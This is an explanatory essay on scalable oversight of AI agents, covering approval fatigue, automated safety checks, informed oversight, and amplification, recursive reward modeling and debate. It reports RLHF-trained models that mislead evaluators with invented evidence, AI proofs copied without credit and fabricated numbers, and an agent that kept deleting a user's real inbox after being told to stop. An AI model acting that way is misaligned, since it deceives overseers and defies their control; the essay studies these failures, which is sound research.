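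They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. The survey and usage data show that people do adapt, but partly by looking less closely.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. In a 2026 consultation by the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a central weakness of human approval. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

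### Spending attention better

A stream of yes-or-no requests may be a poor way to use human overseers, but this doesn't mean that people can't oversee agents. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people something substantial to judge and comes before the agent has done any work. The gap doesn't measure safety, though, because many users probably reject plans for being inconvenient or too complicated rather than dangerous.

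*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a single command. For example, a plan to delete old test files might be sensible, but the command that carries it out might name the wrong folder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), displays that emphasized the overall process instead of each step made people rely on the agent even more.

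Better rules about when to ask could remove most of the requests. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API appeared irreversible, based on its own model's classifications. An agent that asked only about those would make 4 requests in 500 actions. But Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests alone may not improve people's judgment.

| Who decided when to ask (Yan) | Requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked |
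|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user, with rules set in advance | 10.9 | About 20 points fewer than when it asked every time |

The model sent people all 7 unwanted actions and only 3 wanted ones, yet they approved 46% of the unwanted ones. Users who wrote their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked them about an unwanted action, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% among people it asked about everything. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel protected. The session was too short to cause much fatigue, so Yan can't tell whether fewer requests would help over a long day. Some participants who wrote rules also joined after the random assignment had ended.

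In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. The check blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and prompts the user if it blocks too many. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, while the check caught 89% of the same commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and Anthropic called it "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Whether the check is an improvement therefore depends on how attentive the user would have been without it.

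Interruption lets the user decide when to pay attention. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) instead tested an agent that pauses for confirmation at selected points during a long task, rather than only at the end. Among 48 participants, this reduced the time to finish by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it. Users who catch a mistake midway avoid having to redo the later steps. But the time saved doesn't show that people caught more mistakes.

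Human interruption also works only if the agent obeys. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. When an action can't be undone, having the agent pause beforehand is safer than relying on someone to interrupt it.

Organizations can test whether their overseers are paying attention, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and recording who catches them. A reviewer who misses one can take a break or hand over to someone else. Planted errors also make the work less monotonous, which may help people stay alert. But employers could use the records to judge their staff, and reviewers may get good at spotting planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

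## Can overseers judge work they could not do themselves?

An overseer who reads every request carefully can still approve a bad one because they don't recognize what is wrong with it. This becomes more likely as AI systems take on work that their overseers couldn't do. Continual feedback can still work if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Otherwise the overseer's ability limits the system, as it did for Christiano's approval-directed chess player.

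### When checking is easier than doing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one takes a few minutes. The checker confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed clues. Someone who has never solved a sudoku can do this, because the rules list everything that could be wrong.

A long program comes with no such list. It is correct only if it does the right thing for every possible input, and there are usually far too many to try. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs, and a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. So a reviewer has to work out which inputs might cause trouble, and that takes much of the understanding needed to write the program.

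Confirming a flaw is often easy even when finding it is hard. If a colleague names an input that makes a program fail, anyone can run the program on that input and watch it fail. An overseer working alone, however, has to find the flaw first.

### The informed oversight problem

Even an overseer with plenty of time and ability can lack information. In 2016 Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. His example was an AI system meant to produce original art. The overseer may be unable to evaluate a painting without knowing how the system made it, especially which other artworks it drew on, because a copy of an obscure painting looks original to anyone who hasn't seen the source.

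Suppose the system's best original painting deserves a 6 out of 10, and the overseer would give it a 6. A copy of a forgotten masterpiece deserves a 0 as original art, but an overseer who rates only what is on the canvas would give it a 9. Those ratings would train the system to copy.

Even an overseer smarter than the system may be unable to judge its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one, and warns that this arrangement can fail. The rewards work if the weaker agent can't predict when a rating will be too high, because it can then expect a better rating only by doing better work. But a system that has copied a painting may have information about the copying that the overseer lacks. If the copy and an original would look the same, an overseer who sees only the canvas has to give them the same rating, however intelligent the overseer is. A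 smarter overseer might recognize more paintings, but could rule out copying only by knowing every painting the system has seen.

People can judge their own decisions well because they know why they made them. To judge a system's decisions equally well, the overseer needs to see how it reached them. If the system looks up pictures in an external library, the overseer can check which ones it opened, but if it memorized them during training, there is no such record. Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques to recover that information.

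Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in June 2026. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with no published solutions, and 30 experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs. One problem was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published. One system's proof followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Another cited two older authors on the subject but not Schwartz.

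The referees caught the borrowing because they knew the paper. A reader who didn't know it could have checked every step and still credited the system with the central idea. On a computability theory problem, the referees thought it "reasonably likely" that two systems had used a particular mathematician's work without credit, but they inferred this from the resemblance.

Those proofs were mostly correct, so the missing credit did limited harm. In experimental research, a finished paper can hide more serious problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that Beel and colleagues examined an automated research system and found that five of its twelve experiments had failed and four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also describes a test by Luo and colleagues of how well audits detect hidden flaws in AI-generated research. On a balanced set of cases,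 the audits were 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone, little better than chance, and 81.5% accurate with records of how the system had done the work.

Most of that improvement came from information that a reader of the paper would never see. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, therefore paired expert reviews with an audit of each paper's source files. The audit looks for problems such as a method section that doesn't match the code.

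### Three ways to miss a mistake

Overseers can miss a mistake because they don't have time to find it, don't know enough to recognize it, or are persuaded by something that it isn't a mistake, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) illustrates the lack of time with a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, one of which contains an error such as a misplaced minus sign. If each paper took two hours to check, the day's output would occupy 25 mathematicians full-time. They would spend almost all of that time on correct papers and might still miss the error. More reviewers or fewer papers would help.

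More time doesn't necessarily help someone who lacks the knowledge. In a First Proof problem about probability, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that don't seem to appear in the published sources they cited. A careful outsider could have discovered this by looking up the citations. But the referees also constructed a counterexample to one lemma and noticed that a slightly weaker version of another would settle an open conjecture. Without a specialist's knowledge, a reader has no reason to be suspicious when a proof gets such a result in one line.

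Persuasive writing can mislead a reviewer who has both time and knowledge. The First Proof referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by saying that the claim followed from "standard arguments". The detailed steps can make the whole proof look trustworthy.

Training on approvals can reinforce persuasive habits even if the system never reasons about the reviewer or intends to deceive anyone. In that case, reading all of its reasoning would reveal no plan to mislead.

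In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate tractable problems, which better practice could solve within RLHF, from fundamental ones, which require something besides RLHF. They treat mistakes from a lack of time or care as tractable, but consider it a fundamental problem that people can't evaluate hard tasks well and can be misled.

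When the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, what overseers can judge depends on who is available. A company whose programmers don't know cryptography can hire a cryptographer, but it can't hire an expert on a question that no living person understands.

### Experiments on people judging alone

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes more persuasive. People judged answers that two small language models gave before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

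In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They also saw the model's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

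The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and once with one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. In all three cases, training raised approval but barely increased the share of correct answers.

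| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes before and after training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

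The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own three to five tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program looked better to the evaluator than the original model's, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

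As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong. So the flaws in the reward caused most of the damage, and a better reward, where one is available, would prevent much of it.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance. This is a setback for informed oversight, because access to a model's internals helps only if someone can interpret them.

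The experiment's percentages probably don't carry over to frontier models. Its models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, the deadlines were short, and two simple tests are a much weaker check than a serious developer would use. The mechanism could still operate wherever a model trains on judgments that people get wrong in predictable ways.

In a more recent experiment, programmers judged much less code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion was right.

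Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Those who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 for those who rejected it. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted who would do well.

One of the functions returns the numbers that two lists have in common, listing each number once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The faulty assertion keeps the duplicate from the first list and gives 1, 1 as the expected result. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version recognized it as right.

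At these rates, review doesn't filter out much. If one assertion in ten is wrong, and reviewers accept 51% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones, about 7% of the accepted assertions are still wrong. Reviewers also reject 26% of the right ones.

Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. People were more confident with an explanation that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with no explanation, but less accurate than with a complete one. The experiment shows that many experienced people miss mistakes in a single line of code. It can't show how often today's models make such mistakes, because Kaufman and Murali used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

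People with the right training do much better on mathematical proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of AI-written proofs, human graders were 90.4% accurate on the proofs that two of them had graded. GPT-5 working alone was about as accurate, scoring 89.3% on a separate set of 292 proofs, of which only 36% were correct. If human graders were wrong 9.6% of the time on good and bad proofs alike, about 16% of the proofs they accepted from such a set would be wrong. That error rate could be acceptable for training data but not for a result that other mathematicians want to build on.

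Research-level proofs are harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at the first ten First Proof problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

The second batch offers some support for the idea that evaluation is easier than generation. One system solved a problem about random heat flow with an approach that differed from the human solution, and the expert referees could still follow and approve it without having had the idea themselves. But they had to be specialists in the field, and Abouzaid and colleagues had no independent answer key to measure how often the referees were right.

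Checking the proofs was certainly no cheaper than writing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten proofs for a total of $117. The referees met for two days, so if all 30 worked throughout, they spent 60 expert-days on 39 proofs, or about one and a half expert-days on each.

In the natural sciences, even peer review at leading journals leaves problems unmentioned. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the issues raised, 26% appeared only in the AI reviews. Checking the criticisms was slow, taking 469 hours, or almost ten minutes for each one.

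### What computer checking leaves to people

One reply is that people don't have to judge everything themselves, because in some fields software can check the work. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. It can check proofs that are too long or too strange for anyone to follow, and the author's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result.

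Overseers can already judge some of the hardest mathematics without being able to do it themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, proved by an internal model and formalized in Lean. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 human assessments of the results, including some of their own, and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

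The human reviewers made a mistake of their own in an early audit, when they objected that one argument had a probability the wrong way round. They had worked from text that software extracted from the PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their criticism was plausible, but it applied to a formula that wasn't in the paper, and they withdrew it.

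Lean checks a proof only against the statement somebody encoded, so someone still has to make sure that statement is the intended one. For example, anyone can prove that every whole number above 5 and below 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. A similar slip in the definitions could make a formal theorem much weaker than the one announced. Checking the statement is manageable for a well-known conjecture, since it is often short and many mathematicians know what it should be.

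Software is harder, because somebody first has to write down what the program should do. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment checked statements of this kind and accepted about half of the wrong ones. Formal verification can spare people from reading a million lines of code, but they then have to judge the specification.

Tests take less preparation than a formal proof but prove less, because they cover only the inputs someone thought to include. The incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote show that passing a few simple tests establishes little. Passing a larger set of tests that the model has never seen is much better evidence.

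Some properties are easy to leave out of a specification. A program proven to sort a list correctly could also send the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. Lean also accepts a proof copied from Schwartz without attribution, because credit isn't part of the theorem.

Formal checking alone can't settle claims about the physical world. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a result in physics also depends on its modeling assumptions and approximations, and that biology depends even more on whether the theory fits the evidence. If a derivation starts from a false assumption about a protein, its conclusions about the protein are unreliable even if every step is valid.

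Being able to check work more easily than do it is of little use when people can't write down what they want, as with a painting, a eulogy or advice to a friend, or when a plan's effects take decades to appear. Nobody can train a system by waiting 40 years to see how a pension reform turned out, so the overseer has to rate the plan on a forecast, and the rating can be no better than the forecast.

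## How did these doubts lead to amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate?

If an overseer's rating can be no better than the forecast behind it, one remedy is to help the overseer forecast. In 2018, researchers published three methods that use AI systems to help people judge work on difficult tasks. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and the model then learns from those answers. In recursive reward modeling, agents trained on easier tasks help people evaluate agents trained on harder ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a judge decides between them.

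The people who had these doubts about human feedback were mostly the same people who designed the three methods. Their doubts predate Shah's essays on value learning, which set out the difficulties clearly. Shah's essay on human-AI interaction appeared in January 2019, after all three methods, and mentions recursive reward modeling as a possible answer to one of the difficulties it raises.

### From the 2014 essays to the 2018 papers

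Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents, from 1 December 2014, already contains the central idea of improving the overseer along with the agent. An approval-directed agent needs a very able overseer, and at first there isn't one, so Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and making both stronger in parallel.

A follow-up three weeks later explained where the stronger overseer would come from. A person called Hugh rates the actions that an agent called Arthur proposes, and he can ask another copy of Arthur for help. Hugh oversees that copy too, again with Arthur's help. In practice, the real Hugh would give only some of the ratings, and Arthur would learn to predict the rest. Arthur starts as a poor assistant, but as it learns, the two of them become a better overseer than Hugh alone, and their ratings teach Arthur more. This proposal contained most of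 iterated amplification, which a paper tested almost four years later.

In January 2016, Christiano took the idea to its limit. He imagined a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh could consult the same machine. Hugh would then be consulting a copy of himself, who could consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

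"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016 and treated scalable oversight mainly as a shortage of time. According to a footnote, its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors. The footnote links to the blog where Christiano collected his work.

By 2016 there were two worries about overseers, that they might not have enough time to judge everything and that they might be unable to judge some things at all. The reward models in the 2017 Atari experiments helped mainly with time, while the 2018 papers proposed their methods mainly because people might be unable to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) warned that human feedback can fail if a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,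 2018) gave almost the same reason. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) listed things that people would struggle to evaluate, such as machine code, a corporate network or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem.

The debate paper came out in May 2018 and the amplification paper in October, but Irving and colleagues wrote that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification was already attracting criticism before either paper appeared. In March 2018, Yudkowsky drafted *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which responds to earlier descriptions of amplification under the names "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". He couldn't see any concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme would work at once.

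In November 2018, Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. They explained it with an analogy to complexity theory, which they credited to the debate paper.

The researchers who proposed these methods were largely answering doubts about their own earlier ones. Christiano and Amodei worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2017 experiments, debate and amplification. Leike and two of his co-authors on recursive reward modeling had also worked on the 2017 experiments.

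The mistaken story may come from how people came across these ideas. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collected Christiano's essays into a series on the Alignment Forum, dated 29 October 2018. The essay on approval-directed agents reappeared there in November, while Shah's series was coming out. A four-year-old proposal and a new summary of its difficulties would have looked about equally recent to someone who started reading the site that winter.

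### Iterated amplification

The method trains a model, X, with the help of a human expert, H. Christiano and colleagues applied it to answering questions:

1. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone, and asks a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. The person asks more of them, up to a fixed number, and then answers the original question.
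3. A second model, H′, learns to imitate how the person chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers.
4. H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
5. X learns to give these final answers directly, without splitting up the question.
6. The improved X becomes the assistant, and the process continues.

At first X answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle easy questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those next. The person working with copies of X remains slightly more capable than X alone, so X can keep improving by learning from their answers. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person, much like HCH.

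There is no answer key, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits the question and combines the results. In one of the paper's examples, someone has to compare two designs for a public transit system. Waiting to see how each design turns out would take ten years per data point, so the person instead asks about cost, usefulness and risks. Each of these questions splits further, for example into which groups of passengers a design would serve badly. The person then has to decide how much inconvenience a lower cost can justify. X is supposed to learn such value judgments while it learns about transit.

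The 2018 experiments used five puzzles that a computer can check. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. To find where an item ends up after 13 steps, it is enough to ask where it ends up after 6, ask where the resulting item ends up after another 6, and look up one more step. Each question about 6 steps splits into two about 3. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and working out a variable's value from a long chain of definitions.

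Depending on the puzzle, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the answers, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. At a minute per example, a person could produce 24,000 examples in 400 hours, but tens of millions would take decades.

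However, a hand-written program, rather than a person, supplied every split, and always correctly. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can work without an answer key, since X could easily have kept learning from its own early nonsense. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show that people can split up real questions, and they expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

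The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can learn from the result. Christiano and colleagues compared the copies to the staff of an organization, but without office politics or conflicting incentives. The comparison leaves out that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a company can hire people with different training.

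### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues proposed repeating the usual training with a reward model, but giving the person better help each time. The person first trains an agent, A₁, without assistance. A₁ then helps the person evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which later helps with A₃. The help might be a summary, background information or an explanation of what is happening inside the new agent.

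Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions: that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". The recursion cannot start without the second assumption, because the helper's job has to be easier than the job of the agent it helps to evaluate.

Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate a novel properly, a person would have to read all of it. Helpers could instead summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, and so could train agents to do them, even if they couldn't write a good novel.

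The helpers have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies another book, the ratings give the author agent no reason to avoid copying. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could look for what the proposal leaves out.

They also noted that checking isn't always easier than doing. Rating a bare yes-or-no answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. They argued that asking for an explanation solves this, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues shows the risk of relying on that, because the trained model's arguments led people to approve more of its wrong answers. An explanation helps only if the overseer, or a helper, can find the fault in it.

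Leike and colleagues proposed this recursion without testing it and presented it as a research direction that might fail. They reproduced an Atari result that shows why they wanted feedback to continue throughout training. When an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received new feedback, its score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues designed debate for cases where an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find alone. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by playing against copies of themselves, as game-playing programs do.

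In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each statement and been wrong. The debate should end when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

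The full case for Bali is a huge tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, but the judge sees only one path through it. That can be enough if both agents play well, because each picks the branch where the other is weakest. An agent can therefore win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. If Bob had no answer to the passport problem, for example, he would lose even if the beaches were nice.

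All this depends on a claim about people, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this claim as something to test in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to estimate how much a debate could help a judge settle hard questions. It replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that answers true or false in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. H can settle harder questions when the debating agents contribute more.

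| Who takes part | When the answer is "true" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | H(q) is true | P |
| One agent proposes x | Some x makes H(q, x) true | NP |
| One agent proposes x and another replies with y | For some x, H(q, x, y) is true whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| Two agents take turns for a polynomial number of statements | The pattern continues | PSPACE |

Ordinary human feedback corresponds to NP because the system can find solutions that a person couldn't, but the person has to be able to check them. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

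Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, and 97 of them are no greater than 512. Suppose Alice claims there are 173, with 97 in the lower half. That commits her to 76 in the upper half, where there are really 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her claim again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can settle the debate with a few subtractions and one check of whether that number is prime. With a range of 2⁶⁰ numbers, about a billion billion, the debate would take only 60 rounds.

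Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. The proof assumes perfect play and a judge that applies the same rule every time. The prime example also works because the two halves add up exactly to the whole, and evidence about vacations or economic policy often doesn't.

The one experiment with AI agents used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The agents saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time and couldn't lie about what it showed. The winner was the agent whose digit the judge then rated more likely.

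| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest agent wins, if the liar can change its story | Honest agent wins, if the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a strict test, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie worked. Committing the liar to one digit matters so much because the honest agent can then choose pixels that rule out that digit. If the liar claims a 7, for example, the honest agent only has to reveal ink where a 7 has none.

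In many of the successful lies, the dishonest agent passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, looks like an 8 with some strokes missing. The honest agent could have won by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed the agents to reveal only inked pixels. So the rules of a debate can decide whether the honest agent wins, even when it knows the answer.

The judge in this experiment couldn't be flattered, bored or misled by eloquence. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game, using a photo of a cat or dog that the judge couldn't see. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. One debater might claim that a cat's green eye is a blade of grass, and the other could answer that grass would continue above and below it. In informal play, they found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge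 once the players knew how the game worked. They left formal tests with people to later work.

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, but debate can take fewer steps. Suppose a judge must pick the best of 1,000 vacation destinations but can compare only two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification would need about ten levels of questions to narrow the 1,000 down to one. Debate loses this advantage if the model used in amplification learns to ask the most damaging questions instead of imitating the ones people ask.

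### How much would a person read?

Both the debate and amplification papers mention documents of about a hundred pages, so a long report makes a good test case. In this invented example, an AI system has written a 100-page report on replacing a city's water pipes, with 300 words on each page. The report puts the cost over 30 years at $80 million, but it counts the $1 million annual maintenance only once, so the true cost is $109 million. The person checking it reads 250 words a minute.

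Without help, the person has to read all 30,000 words, which takes two hours.

With amplification, the person asks about each of ten chapters and reads ten answers of 100 words. To answer a question about a chapter, a copy of the model would have asked about each page. If people had to do every step themselves, they would read about 41,000 words, more than the report contains. The method saves time because the model has learned to do the lower steps, and the person who judges the report sees only the top one. The error is also easy to miss as answers are combined, since no single page is wrong and somebody has to ask which costs recur every year to find it.

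With recursive reward modeling, one helper summarizes the report in 1,000 words, another covers the calculations in 500, and a third lists the weakest claims in another 500. The person reads all of this plus two full pages of the report to check the helpers' work, for a total of 2,600 words. But the helpers need training first. To rate the summary of a chapter, the person reads 3,000 words of the chapter and 200 of summary, so 300 ratings take 64 hours. If each of the three helpers needed that much training, judging 1,000 reports would take about 365 hours including the training, compared with 2,000 hours without help.

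In a debate, Alice says the total is right, and Bob says it leaves out 29 years of maintenance. Alice might reply that the $1 million covers all 30 years. Bob then shows the judge the line containing the words "per year". With six statements of 50 words each and two quoted passages of 100 words each, the judge reads 500 words. The judge has to know that the passages come from the report, because otherwise Alice could invent a line.

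| Method | Words the person reads | Time | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30,000 | 2 hours | The whole report |
| Iterated amplification | 1,000 | 4 minutes | What ten answers add up to |
| Recursive reward modeling | 2,600 | 10 minutes | What the helpers' findings say about the report |
| Debate | 500 | 2 minutes | Who is right about one disputed line |

All three methods relax the assumption of competence, because the person no longer has to find the error alone. They also relax the assumption of speed, because the person has less to read and each method trains a model of the person's judgments to handle most cases. In amplification this model is H′, and in debate it predicts the judge's verdicts.

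None of these methods makes the overseer more attentive. Someone judging two-minute debates would decide 30 an hour, and Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands more and more often in this kind of work. A careless judge could also do more damage than before, because the same few words now decide the verdict on the whole report.

The three methods also do little to keep human overseers present. Irving and colleagues described alignment as "a training-time problem". After training, a user can ask a debate agent for its answer without running a debate, and a model trained by amplification can answer without splitting the question. This is convenient, but nobody is then checking whether the answers still fit when circumstances change. A developer could keep using any of the methods after deployment, but people would have to stay involved.

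### Is the main problem time or comprehension?

The 2018 papers moved the emphasis from work that people don't have time to judge to work that they can't judge at all. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on the amplification paper, argued for moving it back. He accepted that AI systems may someday take actions that no person could ever understand, but he thought that scalable oversight matters more for actions that people would understand if they investigated long enough. There are too many of these actions for people to spend that long on each.

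For example, suppose a company has $10 million to review a million changes that AI agents make to its software, and an expert costs $100 an hour. That pays for six minutes per change. If an expert needs two working days to find a well-hidden back door, the company can afford to review only 6,250 changes that thoroughly, or about 0.6% of them. If it spent the whole budget on one change, it could buy 100,000 hours of expert work, which would expose almost any back door. So the limit is the budget for each change, rather than people's ability to understand it.

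Shlegeris gave another reason to expect this situation. He thought much of the danger comes from the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, and that these won't be much smarter than people. It seemed implausible to him that such a system could do something dangerous that a project couldn't uncover with its whole budget.

The First Proof results mostly fit his view. Specialists could judge the proofs, but checking thousands of them would take too much of their time. AI systems have since proved results that experts had not, so the assumption that they are "not much smarter than people" looks doubtful in mathematics. People could still assess those proofs with enough time and a proof assistant.

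Other evidence shows that extra time doesn't always help. The programmers who accepted wrong assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment felt confident, so they had no reason to keep looking. A larger budget could have paid for a second opinion or thorough tests, so the problem is partly one of money. But a larger budget can't provide information that nobody recorded, expertise that no one has, or results that are decades away.

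So the two views disagree more about which cases will be common than about what is possible. Shlegeris seems to be right about coding agents and most office work, where people could nearly always work out what an agent did but seldom have the time. For long-range plans, and for systems whose reasons for acting leave no trace, people's ability to understand is a more serious limit than their time.

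Which limit applies determines whether researchers can test a faster method of judging. If people can judge a few cases well with a lot of time and effort, researchers can check whether the faster method reaches the same verdicts on those cases. If nobody can judge any of them, researchers have nothing to compare it with. Shlegeris wanted researchers to plan for the first situation, in which they can label a few examples themselves but find it slow and difficult.

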